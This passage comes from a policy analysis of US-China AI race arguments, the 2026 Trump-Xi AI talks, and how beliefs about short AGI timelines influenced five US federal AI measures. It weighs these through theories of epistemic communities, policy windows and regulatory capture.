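Vance raised the usual objection to a pause in 2025, when he worried about what China would do if America paused. If China will race regardless, most of the dangers of a race will exist anyway, and an American pause would only give China the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, and they think such certainty is unrealistic.

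Their scores can be used to see how much influence restraint would need. Suppose that China is certain to race if America does. If America holds back, suppose that China races anyway with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth:

3 × (1 − p)

With the original scores, racing is worth 2, so restraint is better only if *p* is below one third. With the revised scores, racing is worth 1, and the threshold rises to two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores means much, so these thresholds are illustrative, but they show where the two sides disagree. Someone who fears the dangers of a race can accept a fairly high risk that China will carry on alone, but not a near certainty.

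Officials who are unsure of *p* could try to lower it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor agreements that each side can check, with heavy penalties for cheating, such as economic sanctions. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let companies build dangerous systems without giant data centers, which are the easiest targets. If the data centers become hard to hack, the only threat left will be missiles.

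Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger was instead to race early and use part of the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that a great deal would have to go right for this plan to work. China would have to let the United States approach superintelligence without attacking. Washington would then have to persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules, and would have to care about safety once it was ahead. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

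Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to go to war before it arrives. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* also assumes that the advantage would be enormous, but expects the American and Chinese governments to race anyway, since each knows the technology is unsafe but fears the other more. The two accounts are compatible, because Katzke and Futerman are discussing what governments should do, while *Nuclear fallacy* predicts what they will do.

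Rendall and colleagues are less convinced that war is likely, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Their disbelief would make a deliberate attack less likely, but it could also lead them to ignore the danger of losing control.

### Can race talk make itself true?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in both their papers that talk of a race can persuade China to race, as critics of Aschenbrenner's essay had feared. There is some evidence that such talk has already weakened people in China who want caution. In July 2025, the United States published its AI Action Plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", around the time of a large AI conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said at the conference that the plan made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

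One remark at a conference is weak evidence, and China's own plans are evidence on the other side. The State Council's detailed AI+ plan set no AGI target, even though it was issued in August 2025, a month after the Action Plan and nine months after the congressional commission had called for a race to AGI. The line about "development paths" in the 2026 five-year plan could be a first response to American ambitions, but it could as easily reflect what ChatGPT and DeepSeek had shown was possible. As of late 2026, there was no visible sign that talk of a race had led China to join one.

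American actions have probably influenced Beijing more than American words. The chip controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, whatever its leaders thought of AGI. That industry would also be useful if they later decided to pursue AGI.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American official most involved, had written on X in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. By September he was preparing AI talks with China.

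The United States and China discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the Washington summit. The Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to Zhang's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, which ended on September 26, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

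The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The name doesn't necessarily mean the dialogue is about machines that surpass people, because Trump's order a few days later applied the term to all AI.

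Bessent described the plans in more detail on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Rendall and colleagues recommend something similar because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

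Neither the channel nor the exchange of methods limits what either country may build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen on November 19 he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but China gives up little by taking this position, since a country that is behind has more to gain from common limits. A better test of his sincerity would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

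Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and warm words, but no settlement of the chip dispute. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs were among the things that could end the thaw. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

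## How far the beliefs shaped policy

Rivalry with China helps explain what Washington did about AI between 2022 and 2026, whether or not China was racing toward AGI. Public shocks, the commercial interests of AI companies, and the belief that very capable AI would arrive within a few years also help explain it. These causes often pushed policy in the same direction, so a resemblance between a San Francisco essay and a federal rule is weak evidence that the essay influenced the rule. Three well-known accounts of how outsiders influence policy make different predictions, which can help separate the causes.

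### Experts, windows and capture

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, asked how governments decide what they want when they do not understand a problem. Haas's answer was that they often turn to an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what would solve it
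- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practical work on the problem that they expect to make people better off

Officials need such experts most when they can only partly estimate the consequences of their choices. They want someone to explain how things work, and the experts who do so also pass on their own values and preferred remedies. Officials often don't look for help until there is a crisis. Haas expected experts to have more influence when a government regulates a subject for the first time, because officials then have few settled views. He expected them to keep that influence if they got jobs inside agencies.

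Haas's volume draws on two views of what leaders do after a shock. In one, leaders defer to anyone with credible technical advice, and in the other, they take only advice that serves goals they already have. Experts get meetings and jobs in both cases, but in the second they only supply methods for goals that officials chose without them.

John Kingdon's explanation of policy change in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* depends less on experts agreeing. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy in the late 1970s, and concluded that problems, solutions and politics mostly develop separately. A problem gets attention through a crisis, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing program. Specialists work out solutions at their own pace, often before officials want them, and elections and staff changes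 follow a separate timetable.

Occasionally problems, proposals and politics align, and a "policy window" opens for a short time. A "policy entrepreneur", someone willing to spend time, money or reputation on a proposal, can then present it as the answer to a current problem. If Kingdon is right, shocks and elections largely determine when a government acts, and the proposals already available determine much of what it does.

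The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Later writers also use "regulatory capture" for cases in which companies weaken or prevent rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a company that gets a policy it asked for has not necessarily captured the policymakers.

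*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize that they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for those companies. Haas expected experts to be influential in much the same conditions. Both accounts could therefore explain why White House officials listened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Advice that would cost the adviser's employer money is better evidence for Haas's account.

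### A community of experts, or one side of a dispute?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into a single epistemic community. It studies four ways the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models, and then realizes that the same community increasingly influences the press and policymakers.

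Their definition of an epistemic community is looser than Haas's because it requires only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They set out to explain how the community sustains itself, not whether any law would have been different without it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a close-knit group which relies heavily on trust and reputation can become a monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. If ten people in such a group give an official the same AI timeline, they may all be repeating one estimate.

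Many other AI researchers disagreed with the group about the evidence. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers' agreement averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and academics' averaged 2.4. Yet 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

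The survey is small. One in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The survey also predates the progress of 2025 and 2026, which has probably changed some minds. Field found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research and suggested teaching them its basic concepts. But people who are already worried are more likely to read that research, and the safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning.

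For Haas, a group with common interests can be an epistemic community if its knowledge is settled, but belongs with interest groups and social movements if its knowledge is in dispute. That seems to rule out people with short timelines. However, Haas also allowed that one school within a divided profession could qualify, such as Keynesian economists. Only the school's members need to accept one another's standards of evidence. Adler (1992) found that even the Cold War experts on nuclear arms control were several factions with common rivals.

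People with short timelines share some standards, in that they generally trust scaling laws, METR's task lengths and forecasters' track records more than their critics do, but they disagree about policy. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project, Kokotajlo wanted companies to spend less computing power on AI research, and OpenAI asked for looser chip export rules while Anthropic asked for tighter ones. Haas also regarded cooperation among people with no financial interest in common as a strong sign of an epistemic community, but many lab employees own shares in their companies. The safety community that Ahmed and colleagues describe comes closer to Haas's definition because its members also share values, whereas many investors expect AGI soon without sharing that community's fears.

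In 2023 and 2024, officials could find well-qualified people who disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Haas's account implies that such experts would have little influence on policy about timing and more on matters where they agreed, such as whether dangerous AI deserved attention. The five main federal measures fit this quite well. None gives a date for AGI, but every one since 2023 provides for some kind of testing for dangerous abilities.

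### Hype and lobbying

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI forecasts mainly help investors and company leaders raise money and keep control. "Deep hype" means promising a transformation of civilization that is too vague and open-ended for anyone to check now. It lasts longer than ordinary hype, which often fades when a product disappoints, because the meaning of AGI, its uses and its date all stay uncertain. Warnings of catastrophe also help sustain deep hype by letting company leaders present themselves as guardians of the future.

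The paper is theoretical and relies on statements by prominent people, but Belsunces Gonçalves does not explain how they were chosen. It also wrongly places the March 2023 pause letter after Altman's testimony that May. Its account fits some forecasts better than others. Altman's forecast of superintelligence in a "few thousand days" cannot be checked before 2030, but Anthropic gave the White House a date of late 2026 or 2027, and the AI Futures Project publishes its dates and its reasons for changing them. Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as almost entirely speculative, a view that is much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. The paper's point about vagueness is still useful, because officials who want more power plants and officials who want more testing can both use a term with no fixed meaning.

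In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues studied companies' influence through 17 interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, with people who had observed it closely. Most were Americans, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and think tank experts. The researchers found them through public lists, web searches and referrals, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. A sample like this can show how companies exert influence but not how often, and it leaves out the companies' own view.

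In 15 of the 17 interviews, people named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One tactic they described was arguing that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13 interviews. Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, a suspicion Hawley and Vance had voiced, and two of them doubted that it applied. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by then.

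*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but agrees that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades. Altman was an exception when he asked for licensing in 2023, but he soon stopped asking.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate influence and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. But the articles covered the negotiation of the EU's AI law and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, not decisions made in Washington. The counts also show how often journalists reported a tactic, not how often it worked.

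Neither study is much help with foundations and think tanks. Wei and colleagues asked about industry, so Open Philanthropy's grants and RAND's help with drafting mostly fall outside their subject. Wei was a fellow at RAND at the time.

### Five measures compared

Haas proposed a laborious test of a community's influence, in which a researcher identifies its members and their beliefs, traces what they did, looks for outcomes they prevented, and considers what would have happened without them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later studies looked at scientists and at single cases. Comparing several measures makes it harder to pick only the one that suits a theory.

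The verdicts in the table come from a short version of Haas's test. High confidence means newly released documents would probably not change the verdict, medium means they might, and low means the verdict is little better than a guess.

| Measure | Did the belief come first? | Did people who held it have access? | Does the text show it? | Would rivalry with China or a shock have produced the same rule? | Influence of the belief, and confidence |
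|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Yes, among people who funded early research | Probably; former Georgetown center staff worked in the White House | No; officials cited weapons and surveillance | Rivalry: very likely for chip-making tools, probably for chips | Small, mostly through earlier funding. Medium |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Yes, in the form that the next models might be dangerous | Yes; RAND staff helped draft it | Partly; it covers models larger than any then known, and loss of control | ChatGPT: an order of some kind, but probably not this reporting rule | Large for the reporting rule, small for the rest. High |
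| Security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes; Buchanan advised the president | Partly; it expects progress to continue and tests models acting alone | Rivalry: most of it, but probably not those tests | Moderate. Medium |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Some; companies sent advice, but leading advisers soon dismissed the forecasts | Barely | Rivalry: nearly all of it | Small. High |
| Trump's hacking order, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, but so did opponents | No; it covers only hacking | Shock: yes, once officials had seen what Mythos could do | Small and indirect. High that the shock mattered most, low on the size of the indirect part |

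The belief influenced some of the five measures much more than others. The wording of each measure and what officials would likely have done otherwise are better evidence of that influence than timing or access. The belief predated all five measures, and people who held it could usually reach officials, so neither fact can explain the differences.

The National Security Commission on AI recommended much the same limits on chip-making tools without expecting AGI soon, which is unusually good evidence that those controls could have come about without a belief in short timelines. The case is less clear for finished chips. Commerce chose which ones to restrict partly by how fast they exchange data with other chips, which matters a great deal for training large models but also helps supercomputers simulate weapons. Analysts at the Georgetown center seem to have supplied methods to officials who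 already wanted to hold China back.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the best evidence that beliefs about AI timelines changed federal rules. ChatGPT had opened a policy window, and Matheny already had a reporting rule to propose, which is close to what Kingdon would predict. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the AI safety community's success to proposals like this one that officials could put into effect.

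Without such a proposal, alarm about ChatGPT would probably still have led to an order on discrimination, jobs and faked images, which all worried senators that year. But an official worried only about existing chatbots had little reason to write a rule for much larger models. Rivalry with China does not explain the rule well, since the rule put a new duty on American companies. Regulatory capture does not explain it well either, since some of the labs disliked it. Still, the rule rested on a modest belief about the next generation of models.

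The conclusion about the 2024 memorandum relies partly on Buchanan's account of his own expectations. He gave it after leaving office, when people tend to describe their decisions as more consistent than they were. The memorandum's classified annex could also strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

The Action Plan is the strongest case for the capture account, because the White House was sympathetic to much of what OpenAI and Google had requested. But Vance's Paris speech came before their letters, so the companies may have been telling the administration what it already thought. Anthropic also found its own advice in the plan. When companies with different requests can all claim success, a match between a letter and a policy is weak evidence that the letter shaped the policy. Stronger evidence would be the White House giving up something it wanted because a company objected.

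In May 2026, objections from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg held up the hacking order until the White House had weakened it. Their influence can explain why the order was so weak, but the White House wanted an order because of Mythos. Kingdon's account explains both the order and its weakness, since Mythos opened a policy window, the government already had a testing center and voluntary agreements to build on, and opponents nearly closed the window.

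Belief in short timelines may still have affected how officials learned of the danger, because Anthropic was already looking for it. A company that was not looking might have released a similar model to everyone, and officials might have learned of the danger from an attack. They would very likely have acted then too, perhaps more harshly. The belief may therefore have changed the timing and tone of the policy more than its direction.

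### When the officials changed

Haas recommended comparing periods when a community is active in government with the periods before and after. January 2025 allows a rough version of this comparison, because most of the White House officials who took the evidence for short timelines seriously left that month, while the evidence itself did not get weaker. Within five months, the government had dropped the reporting rule and removed loss of control from the American testing center's duties. Britain's institute, which had access to the same research, kept studying that danger.

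Who held office mattered a great deal, and the technical evidence did not persuade every government that saw it. But beliefs about AI may not explain all of the difference between the Biden and Trump administrations, because the Republican Party had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on the same day as many other Biden orders. Partisanship would have ended the reporting rule even if Trump's advisers had expected AGI within a year, though they might then have replaced it with something similar.

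The test also makes the belief look more successful than it was, because it covers only five measures that presidents or agencies adopted and leaves out proposals that failed. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in 2025. All three proposals had prominent supporters and reached Congress, but none became law.

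One study in Haas's volume, of the economists who planned the postwar economy, found that experts could agree only on questions removed from the "political whirl". AI policy shows a similar pattern. The belief most clearly influenced how large a training run must be to trigger a report and which behaviors a small office tests for, details that few voters or members of Congress ever argued about. It had much less effect on chip sales to China, state laws and compulsory licensing, which companies and politicians fought over in public.
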